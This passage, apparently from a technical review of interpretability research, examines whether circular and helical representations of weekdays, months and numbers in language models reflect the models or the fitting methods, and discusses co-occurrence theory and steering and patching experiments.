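Finally, a periodic spline always produces a closed curve, even when the data don't form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues used a less restrictive method for a network that predicts video frames of a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's position into 100 bins and fitted a smoothing spline, which can miss the bin averages slightly to keep the curve smooth. The curve closed in a PCA plot even though the positions run from one end of a track to the other, because the network's activations are similar for frames at the two ends, the wall and the goal.

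## How much of the shape the method supplies

Some of the regularity in a fitted curve would appear with any activations. How much depends mainly on the number of label values and on how many coordinates or functions the fit can combine. Figures marked "own calculation" below are derived from those numbers, not taken from the papers.

### Fitting a circle to days in the wrong order

A linear map can send the seven centroids for the days of the week exactly onto seven points of a circle if the centroids are in general position, meaning that they span six dimensions. Each coordinate of the circle gives seven equations, one per day, and the map has thousands of weights to satisfy them. The fit is equally perfect whether the days follow calendar order around the circle or any other order, such as one that starts Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday.

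Using PCA to reduce the activations to five coordinates removes less of this freedom than one might expect. In a smaller case, with three labels and one coordinate, the activations lie at 1, 0 and −1, and the target is some ordering of the same three values. Two of the six possible orderings give an R squared of 1 and the other four give 0.25, so the average is 0.5 even though most of the orderings are wrong.

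The general rule for n label values and k coordinates is (own calculation)

$$\text{average } R^2 \text{ over all orders} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

After we subtract their mean, the seven cosines assigned to the days form a vector in a six-dimensional space. Weighted sums of the five coordinates can reach five of those six dimensions. Averaged over every order of the days, the vector's squared length is spread evenly over all six, so the fit captures five sixths of it.

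Fitting a circle to the weekdays in a random order gives an average R squared of 5/6, or 0.83, on the data used for the fit. For months, the average is 5/11, or 0.45. An R squared of 0.83 corresponds to a typical error of 0.41 radii, a little under half the distance between neighbouring days. A probe fitted to days in a random order would therefore still tend to place most of them nearest to their assigned positions.

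Adding prompts about the same days does not solve the problem. Engels and colleagues used 49 weekday prompts, but these covered only seven days. If Monday and Thursday swap places on the circle, all seven prompts about each day move together. Some of the five coordinates may describe differences between prompts about the same day, so 5/6 is an upper limit on the average here, though the average can still be high. Testing on held-out prompts has the same weakness, because the training set contains other prompts about the same days.

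A fair control shuffles the labels by day, so that every prompt about Monday gets the same new label. If we instead shuffle them prompt by prompt, so that some Monday prompts become Tuesdays and others become Fridays, the average R squared falls to 5/48, or about 0.10 (own calculation). Comparing a real fit with this lower figure makes the fit look much more impressive than it is.

Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the year from word vectors. They used 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 for training and another 60 for testing, and repeated this 100 times for each number of principal components. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the probes fit the training years perfectly, but their error on the test years peaked. A ridge penalty removed the peak.

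### Waves that pass through any seven points

The encoding fit has its own version of the problem. A harmonic is a sine and cosine pair that completes a whole number of cycles over the week. With three harmonics, the curve for day j is

$$\bar{x}_j = c + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\left[u_k\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{7} + v_k\sin\frac{2\pi kj}{7}\right]$$

The curve has seven unknown vectors (c and the three pairs of u and v) and seven centroids to match. It therefore passes through every centroid, wherever they lie, and its R squared is always 1.

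A more informative number is the first harmonic's share of the variance between centroids:

$$S_1 = \frac{\lVert u_1\rVert^2 + \lVert v_1\rVert^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(\lVert u_k\rVert^2 + \lVert v_k\rVert^2\right)}$$

A perfect circle has a first-harmonic share of 1. Under shuffling, the average share is 1/3 (own calculation). Rearranging the week in steps of two gives Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. A wave that completes one cycle in this order completes three cycles in calendar order. In steps of three, it completes two. The first-harmonic shares of the calendar order and these two rearrangements are therefore the shares of the three harmonics in calendar order, which add to 1. All 360 ways of arranging seven days around a loop fall into 120 such trios, each with an average share of 1/3.

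For twelve months the average is 2/11, or 0.18, so a high share means more for months than for weekdays.

A high first-harmonic share doesn't show that the points form a loop. Seven evenly spaced points on a straight line have a share of 0.66 (own calculation). This equals the R squared for predicting the day's number from its position on a circle, because both measure the fraction of a line's variance that a single cycle of a wave explains. The directions u₁ and v₁ distinguish the two cases. They are parallel if the points lie on a line, and perpendicular and equal in length if the points form a circle.

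### Overlap among the helix's terms

The number helix starts from a better position because it has 100 label values. Its period-2 sine is zero at every integer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the corresponding column of the fitted matrix had negligible size. That leaves eight nonzero terms. When the integers are shuffled, these terms account for an average of 8/99 of the variance after centring, which gives the figure of about 8%.

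| Fit | What it can combine | Average when labels are shuffled (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle from 7 full centroids | all 6 dimensions | 1 |
| Circle from 7 centroids after PCA | 5 of 6 dimensions | 0.83 |
| Circle from 12 centroids after PCA | 5 of 11 dimensions | 0.45 |
| First harmonic's share, 7 centroids | 2 of 6 dimensions | 0.33 |
| First harmonic's share, 12 centroids | 2 of 11 dimensions | 0.18 |
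| Helix for 100 integers | 8 of 99 dimensions | 0.08 |

The eight terms are not independent. Between 0 and 99, a sine with period 100 is positive for the first half of the range and negative for the second, so it tends to fall as the numbers rise. Its correlation with the straight line is −0.78, so the two share about 61% of their variance (own calculation; the share approaches 6/π² as the list of numbers grows).

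The overlap between the line and the wave makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the slow part of the curve. Raising one coefficient and adjusting the other changes the fitted points very little. The overlap makes the standard errors of both coefficients about 1.6 times as large as they would be without it (own calculation).

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the nine directions fitted in GPT-J's activation space were mostly perpendicular to each other, with the notable exception of those for the line and the period-100 sine. Some of the similarity between these two directions could come from the regression, because the two functions are negatively correlated. Errors in their coefficients therefore tend to go the same way, which pushes the fitted directions together.

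### A picture that always contains the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark drew their plots of the number helix with the pseudo-inverse C†. The method guarantees the average shape of these plots, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

Write each activation as the fitted point plus an error:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top + e_a$$

Least squares chooses C so that the errors have no remaining relationship with the basis. For each basis function, the sum over all integers of the error times the function's value is zero. If we leave out the period-2 sine, the columns of C will normally be independent, so C†C is the identity matrix. The projected point is then

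$$C^\dagger h_a = B(a)^\top + C^\dagger e_a$$

The first term on the right is the ideal helix, which would appear for any data. The second is scatter, which also has no remaining relationship with the basis. Fitting a helix to the plotted points would recover exactly the helix we started with.

The plots also mark the mean position of each group of numbers, such as all those ending in 7. These means are even more constrained than the individual points. Provided the regression includes a constant, the following holds (own calculation):

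- In the period-2 panel, the means for even and odd numbers fall exactly at 1 and −1.
- In the period-5 panel, the five means can depart from a regular pentagon only in a pattern with period 2.5.
- In the period-10 panel, the ten means can depart from a regular decagon only in patterns with periods 2.5 and 3.33.

So any information about the data is in the scatter, and even the scatter can mislead. If GPT-J stored the integers as an unordered list, with every activation equally far from every other, there would be no line and no cycles. The regression would explain only 8/99 of the variance, yet the plot would show a perfect helix with no scatter, for any ordering of the integers (own calculation). This is because the errors would all be perpendicular to the helix's eight directions, and the projection discards anything perpendicular to them. This is the seven-centroid problem with 100 points.

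Before fitting anything, Kantamneni and Tegmark compared GPT-J's activations for each pair of integers and found that both the distance and the cosine similarity varied periodically, most visibly with period 10. Among the integers 0 to 9, the distance between two activations grew roughly in proportion to the difference between the numbers. If GPT-J stored numbers as an unordered list, all the distances would be equal. These comparisons are better evidence of structure than the helix plots because they don't assume sines or cosines.

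### Results that the method cannot supply

Some results depend on the activations and can't be guaranteed by the fitting method. One is success on label values left out of the fit, as when the helix predicted activations for held-out integers. For weekdays, this would mean leaving out every prompt about one day. A probe with five coordinates and a constant can still match the other six days exactly, so the training score would be uninformative and the test would be where the probe places the seventh day.

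A fitted shape is less likely to come from the method alone if the fit fails when the labels are shuffled, as the number helix did when the integers were out of order. The same is true if the fit fails at neighbouring periods, as in the sweep by Feucht and colleagues.

The shortest closed route through the weekday centroids is different because it uses no target. There are 360 possible routes (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 divided by 2, since the starting day and the direction don't matter). If every order were equally likely, calendar order would be shortest about 0.3% of the time (own calculation). Twelve months have 19,958,400 possible routes, so the same result for months would be overwhelming evidence that the order is in the activations.

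Gupta and colleagues measured the routes in the full activation space, so every difference between the seven centroids affected the distances, including any peculiarities of the words themselves. Calendar order had to be strong enough to show up despite the other differences.

The test can't establish that the days of the week form a closed loop. If seven points lie in order along a half circle, the shortest closed route also visits them in order and then returns from the last to the first. The same is true for the corners of any convex polygon. The angles in the PCA plane are better evidence of a loop. A half circle would have left a gap of 180 degrees, but no gap between neighbouring days was larger than about 60 degrees.

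PCA found that plane without using the labels, yet 96% of the variance within it was between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues used the labels only to average and colour the points. They drew the ring as a spline through the seven centroids in calendar order, and they point out that interpolation alone determines its shape between the days.

### Deriving the circle from word counts

A researcher can also remove the freedom to choose a shape by predicting it before looking at any activations. Karkada and colleagues did this for word embeddings. They start from a table that compares how often words i and j occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

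$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

Here P with two indices is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P with one index is the probability of a single word. An entry is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

Karkada and others showed earlier that models such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each learned eigenvector becomes one principal component of the word vectors, whose amplitude is the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

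As mentioned earlier, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and a table with exactly this property has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. To see why the waves appear, write c(d) for the entry of two months that are d apart, and multiply the table by a cosine that completes k cycles per year. The result for month i is

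$$\sum_j c(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{12}$$

All we have done is count months from i instead of from January. Since the year wraps round, the sum on the right covers the same twelve intervals for every i. Expanding the cosine of a sum gives one part with cos(2πkd/12) and one with sin(2πkd/12). The sine part cancels, because three months later and three months earlier have the same entry but opposite sines. What remains is

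$$\left[\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}$$

The bracket doesn't depend on i, so the table only rescales the cosine. By the same argument, it rescales the sine by the same factor, so the waves come in pairs and each pair traces a circle.

For example, a made-up table for the four seasons has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

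| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cosine with one cycle per year is (1, 0, −1, 0). Applying the table to it gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for winter, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for spring, −0.8 for summer and 0 for autumn, which is the cosine multiplied by 0.8. The sine, (0, 1, 0, −1), is also multiplied by 0.8. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is multiplied by only 0.2, so the cosine and sine dominate and the seasons lie close to a circle.

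The prediction includes amplitudes as well as periods. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the interval. For many evenly spaced points on a loop, the variance of the nth harmonic is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$$

where σ measures how far the association reaches. Faster waves are always weaker. However, under this formula's exact version for twelve points, the first harmonic can never hold more than about 63% of the variance between months (own calculation), compared with 18% for months in random order. The theory therefore predicts a loop with substantial ripples. In three dimensions the months form a saddle, which researchers have nicknamed a Pringle after the potato crisp.

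Years don't wrap round, so the sum over intervals is cut off at both ends and the circulant argument fails. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately and found that the components are still waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Over the whole range, the first completes between 0.5 and 1 cycles, and the second between 1 and 1.5. Plotting one against the other gives an open bend like the semicircle that Tiblias and colleagues found for twentieth-century dates.

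### How well the predictions held

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, which contained 2.72 billion tokens after they discarded all but the 25,000 most common words. They estimated σ from these counts, not from the word vectors it was meant to explain. The predictions matched both the word vectors and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

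The match with Gemma's activations is stronger evidence than the match with the word vectors. Karkada and colleagues calculated the word vectors directly as eigenvectors of the table, as a stand-in for training. If the table is nearly circulant, those vectors have to be nearly sinusoidal. Their match therefore confirms the empirical finding that the months are used in nearly the same way in Wikipedia, but it doesn't test how networks learn. The match with Gemma's activations does test this, because Gemma learned by predicting text and nobody gave it the table.

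The departures from the predicted curves are instructive, since neither the theory nor the fitting put them there:

- "May" is also a verb, which displaced it from the circle of word vectors. Karkada and colleagues left it out when calculating the principal components. In Gemma it was displaced when the prompt was the bare word, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is".
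- The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.
- Gemma reads years digit by digit, and its activations for years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 resembled each other more than the theory predicts.

The theory also mispredicts the overall size of the curves, though it predicts the relative amplitudes. Karkada and colleagues attribute this error to negative eigenvalues in the real table, which the simplest version of the theory assumes do not exist.

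To test the effect of removing sentences that contain two months, Karkada and colleagues edited the co-occurrence table rather than the text. They set each entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only by chance, and left the sentences' other words in the counts. The months still formed a circle in vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and the similarities between these vectors were close to the entries' original values.

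The order of the months came from seasonal words such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". In a vocabulary with many such words, the seasonal pattern has large eigenvalues, and blanking out 144 entries barely changes it. A much smaller table with the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover it.

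Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by how closely each word's vector followed the months around the year. This selection already used the order of the calendar, which weakens the small test. But adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

### Symmetries other than the calendar's

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument to other kinds of symmetry. It uses groups, which are sets of moves that you can combine and undo. Shifting every month forward by the same amount is one such move. If every move in a group leaves the table of associations unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the word vectors. For shifts around a loop, the patterns are sines and cosines. Other groups have their own equivalents, called irreducible representations.

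Storan and colleagues first repeated the months test on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million words long. Replacing each entry in the table with the average for its interval preserved most of the variation, with an R squared of 0.87. The first two pairs of components should advance by 30 and 60 degrees per month, and the median steps were 31 and 66 degrees. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

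They also shuffled the months to measure the similarity expected by chance. The average fell to 0.35 rather than zero because the comparison allows the researcher to rotate or flip each predicted circle to match the data, and even that small amount of freedom produces some agreement.

The second test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians have long known that moving a piece up or down in pitch, or turning its chords upside down so that major becomes minor, keeps many of the relationships between chords. If both changes leave the chord statistics the same, a table with 300 separate entries reduces to 19 numbers. Those 19 numbers explained 82% of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

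The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor. The strongest pair of components formed these rings and put the chords in the order of the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The average cosine similarity was 0.98. As with the months, the vectors came directly from the table, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that the rings are guaranteed once the symmetry holds. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of chords, is a more independent check. Its activations had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91, although Storan and colleagues took the sizes and relative positions of the rings from those activations.

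The third test built on Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich's finding that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that corresponds to their positions in the sky. If associations depend only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts a sphere and also finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of faster waves on a circle. Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the existing activations. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components mostly matched the plain sphere and the next four matched the first set of finer patterns. Five of the seven models had the same ordering.

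I find this the most persuasive of the three tests because it predicted a feature of the data that the people who first described the sphere had not reported. The supporting evidence from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books for any whose word associations tracked positions in the sky. Four passed at the 5% level, and I calculate that about one would pass by chance. In those four books, the stars matched the predicted sphere with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when shuffled. But choosing books because they tracked the sky makes some agreement likely, as Storan and colleagues partly recognise.

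They also caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry, and that the theorems cover word vectors. Applying the theorems to a language model's activations assumes that they hold there too. The evidence supports this assumption in these cases, but it may fail in others.

### What a prediction changes

A circular probe with five coordinates has ten weights and two constants to adjust, and the researcher has usually chosen the period as well. In the months test of Storan and colleagues, the symmetry fixed the periods and the word counts fixed the relative sizes of the circles, so each circle could only be rotated and flipped. A good match is stronger evidence there because there were far fewer ways to get one by accident. The prediction could also have failed in ways that a fit cannot, for example if the second circle had been larger than the first.

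But the same theory makes a successful sinusoidal fit less surprising. Sines and cosines appear whenever the statistics of items on a loop depend only on the intervals between them, and similar waves appear for items on an open line. These waves can arise without arithmetic or a circular mechanism inside the network, which is consistent with GPT-2 having circles for weekdays and months without being able to add them.

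A departure from the expected waves is still informative. If the association between numbers simply faded with the difference between them, the amplitudes of the waves would fall steadily as their periods got shorter, as they do for months, and period 10 would not stand out from 9 or 11. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J must come from something else, such as text in which numbers ten apart are more closely associated than numbers nine apart. That would still be a symmetry of the kind Karkada and colleagues describe, but one specific to the decimal system.

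## What steering and patching show about the weekday and month circles

Word statistics can place the months on a circle even if a model doesn't calculate with that circle, so researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does. If a prompt asks which month comes six months after August, for example, a model could go halfway round the circle from August to February. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer and can start from a circle of months.

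Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method. They studied questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

### Trouble after December

An early clue was that the model made more mistakes when it had to count past the end of a cycle. Feucht and colleagues asked it to add every number of months from 1 to 24 to each month. It was always right when the answer fell within the same calendar year, as in "three months after June", but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 65% when counting weekdays past Sunday, and from 100% to 61% when counting hours past midnight.

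A model that added months by rotating around a circle should be just as accurate on questions that pass December, because a circle has no first month. Those questions tend to have larger offsets, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy. But even with offsets of 12 or less, the model got only about two thirds of them right (own calculation).

Llama-3.1-8B also did poorly when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 7, 12 or 24, but it did better when the same calculations were about days, months or hours.

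### Where the model combines the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues began by copying whole activations between prompts, for example from the last token of "two days after Monday" to the same position in "five days after Thursday". When they did this at layer 15, the model answered Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. So by that layer the offset has reached the last token, but the starting day has not.

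The day arrives a few layers later, when the offset is already there. Copying the whole activation then moves both at once. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions to copy and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\right)$$

Here h_o is the activation from the original prompt, and h_c is the activation from a second prompt. The columns of R are the learned directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose the original prompt is "two months after April" and the second is "six months after October". To find the directions for the starting month, training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the patched model outputs December, which is two months after October.

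They trained separate directions for the starting value, the offset and the answer, using up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. The table shows how often swaps at layer 18 gave the expected answer. They swapped the starting value and offset just before the layer's MLP, and the answer just after it.

| Swapped quantity | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Plain sums |
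|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Offset | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Answer | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points after the MLP at layer 18. The model has evidently combined the month with the offset by then, so this MLP does a large part of the calculation.

The scores warrant some caution because eight directions have 32,768 trained entries and the test swaps were not very new. The model answered only about 70 weekday prompts correctly, which gives about 4,900 ordered pairs, and Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs for training and testing (own calculation). Most test swaps must therefore recombine prompts already used in training. This doesn't explain the sudden change at layer 18, since the method was equally flexible at every layer.

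Circular probes on the top five principal components recovered a circle across the layers at the token naming the day or month. At the last token, the probes did not reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had formed.

This suggests that the model adds without a circle of months, but a failed probe is weak evidence on its own, because a circle at layer 18 could lie outside the top five components.

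### Swapping 6+8 with six months after August

Swapping activations between different kinds of question provides much better evidence. Feucht and colleagues pooled the learned answer directions for sums with those for months, then copied the component of the "6+8=" activation along these directions into a question about months. If the model were representing the sum as the ordinary number 14, it should now answer February, because 14 − 12 = 2.

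The model gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, swaps at layer 18 gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. The model output the copied number only in the hours task, where the answers are numbers. Feucht and colleagues had trained each set of directions on only one kind of question, so training could not have fitted the directions to these cross-task swaps.

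Swapping in the reverse direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made the model answer 14. Swaps from months to sums gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. They never raised the probability of a month's name.

Counting from January as 1, sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but swaps that copied them into a plain sum produced different numbers. I think this is the strongest evidence against calculation on the month circle at this layer, because that circle has only one position for March.

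The same method can show which step caused a wrong answer. Among month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The answers that were 100 too high also fit this account. A swap from "six months after August" raised the probability of both 14 and 114. These two numbers have the same positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so these positions cannot be used to distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds for sums this small.

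The weekday results are less tidy. With Monday as 1, sums copied from weekday questions came out four too high, so a sum of 6 appeared as 10. Feucht and colleagues therefore treated Monday as 5 when copying sums into weekday questions. In the steering experiments described next, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes the account somewhat easier to fit to them, though a constant shift could not create an orderly pattern where there was none.

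### Steering months with waves learned from sums

If the model adds months as ordinary numbers, steering with probes trained on sums should also change its answers about months. Feucht and colleagues tested this with the Fourier probes they had trained on plain addition. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

For each period T, they read the current sine and cosine from the activation and calculated the radius r, the point's distance from the centre. They then moved the activation towards a new position on the circle:

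$$\left(\alpha r \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \alpha r\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

Here n′ is the target sum and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the point would move around the circle without changing its distance from the center. The periods were 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months and 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, so neither list included 12 or 7.

Steering at layer 18 moved probability, averaged over prompts, to the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes' training data contained no calendar questions, so the probes could not have learned which directions predict February. This makes the result more convincing than the same result from a probe trained on months.

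However, Feucht and colleagues used α = 10, which puts each point at ten times its ordinary distance from the centre. The need for such a large factor suggests to them that these waves alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation. Results also varied between prompts, with steering largely failing for "three months after January" but working for most targets with "seven months after January".

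*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's shorter account of the same work, says in a footnote that the story is "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles. Its conclusion is less cautious: "The proof is in the steering". I put more weight on the swaps, which used activations from other prompts without enlarging them.

Evidence from individual neurons also supports the account. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs lie largely along the answer directions for sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays (with offsets of up to one cycle for months and weekdays). Keeping these 28 and setting the rest of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86% on sums, 78% on months and 90% on weekdays.

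The neurons' responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. At least one neuron that distinguishes even from odd sums is also among those selected for weekdays. This would be strange if the model tracked only positions in the week, because sums of 6 and 13 give the same weekday, but 6 is even and 13 is odd.

These findings come from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July". They also leave open how the later layers turn 14 into February.

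### Does this conflict with the earlier circle interventions?

Engels and colleagues had already changed models' answers by moving an activation to a different day's position on a fitted circle. They concluded that the circles were "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their measurements are compatible with those of Feucht and colleagues, although the two groups' conclusions seem to conflict.

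Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the starting day, before the model had moved information about the day to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that token. Suppose the prompt is about two days after Monday, and a researcher moves Monday's activation to Friday's position. The model will output Sunday whether it turns two steps around a circle or converts Friday to a number, adds 2 and converts the total back to a day. The intervention therefore shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but it cannot show how the model then computes the answer.

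The disagreement is therefore about interpretation. The circle is causally important as an input, but Llama-3.1-8B appears to do the addition itself with ordinary numbers. Engels and colleagues studied the closely related Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may not extend to other models, so Mistral 7B could work differently.

One way to tell rotation from conversion would be to start at a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday and add two days. If the model rotates the point, the result should be halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. If it first converts the point to a particular day, the answer should jump from Wednesday to Thursday as the starting point moves from Monday towards Tuesday. This raises the question of whether points between the days represent anything in the model.

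### Smooth changes near the output

The main evidence that they do comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.1 8B along a spline through the average activations for the seven weekday answers. They steered at the last token of the prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They tested 50 points along the spline between one day and another, averaging the model's output over 16 prompts at each point.

Steering along the spline moved probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along a straight line between the same endpoints made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jumping "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words were more likely than any single day, month, letter or age.

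To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. They recorded the probability of each day and the combined probability of everything else, averaged these over prompts with the same answer, and took square roots so that ordinary distances would be suitable for comparing probabilities. They then drew a spline through the seven averages. The score is the sum of the distances from the steered outputs to this spline.

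| Task | Steering along the spline | Steering along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of the gap between spline and straight-line steering could come from a difference in how Wurgaft and colleagues applied them. When steering along the spline, they changed only the top 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place, but when steering along a straight line, they replaced the whole activation.

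The output curve has the same weakness as the activation curve, because the spline supplies every point between the seven averages. A low score shows that the steered outputs resemble blends of neighbouring days, but it doesn't show that the model would produce those blends without steering.

Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Distances along curves through the same ordered points are usually correlated to some extent. On any open curve, the path from age 20 to 80 is longer than the path from 30 to 40, so the correlation for ages would be high even if the individual step lengths were unrelated.

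In a more informative reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They restricted the search to 32 principal components but did not require the activations to follow the spline. The resulting paths matched the spline with an R squared of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for a straight line. The bend in the activation curve therefore helps produce orderly outputs at this layer.

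Engels and colleagues inferred that the circle represents time as continuous from different evidence, the shifts caused by phrases such as "very late on Monday".

### Steps when steering early

Gupta and colleagues tested both lines of evidence and concluded that the weekday ring behaves more like seven separate states. They fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2, which leaves most of the network to process the change. For a prompt that names day s, the steered activation is

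$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

Here a is the prompt's activation, c is the centroid for the prompt's day, and σ(u) is a point on the spline. The formula changes the day's average contribution and keeps the rest of the activation.

The main experiments took measurements at the final full stop of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". The seven weekday names together have only about 2% of the next-word probability there, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. If the model had to answer with a weekday, choosing one of seven words could itself produce steps.

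When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The activation at layer 28 showed the same pattern, and the difference between slow and rapid change grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a smoother response.

They repeated the experiment with the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced steps again, while steering the answer position at layer 28 was smooth. The choice of prompts therefore cannot explain the difference between the two studies.

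The layers where steering works also fit Feucht and colleagues' account well. Steering the weekday token gave the correct answer about 70% of the time until layer 14, but no longer worked by layer 22. Steering the answer position started working at layer 18 and gave the correct answer 83% of the time by layer 31.

Smooth steering near the output is weak evidence that the model uses points between days, because at layer 28 the remaining layers turn changes in the activation fairly directly into changes in the output scores. A point between Monday and Tuesday will tend to raise the scores of both words, even if the model never produces that point itself.

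### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues next measured how much a very small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The Jacobian lists these effects as rates of change, one for each pair of input and output coordinates. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures sensitivity to changes in any direction.

They calculated sensitivity at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. It had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

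Earlier work found that small changes to the activations a model ordinarily produces tend to have little effect. By that reasoning, the seven minima mark activations the model ordinarily produces, and the spline between them passes through activations it does not.

The effect's size depends greatly on the direction of the small change. The table shows sensitivity between the days divided by sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring itself. A value of 1 means the two are equal.

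| Direction of change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, moving along the ring has almost four times as much effect between days as at a day, which is the same step pattern measured another way. The overall sensitivity differs by only 12%, so the striking map of seven spokes shows a fairly small contrast. GPT-2 XL has almost no contrast except along the ring.

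The model's choice between weekday names amplifies the pattern but is not its only source. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the 14 weekday tokens from the output probabilities, the changes became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The seven peaks also appeared with random sets of other words.

Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers do not fully understand why regions of low sensitivity form, or whether they reliably mark ordinary activations. Because the study reused the spline from Wurgaft and colleagues, the high sensitivity between days could partly reflect where that spline goes. Varying the distance from the centre tests some other paths, but one that left this surface could behave differently.

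### Clock times lie mostly outside the ring

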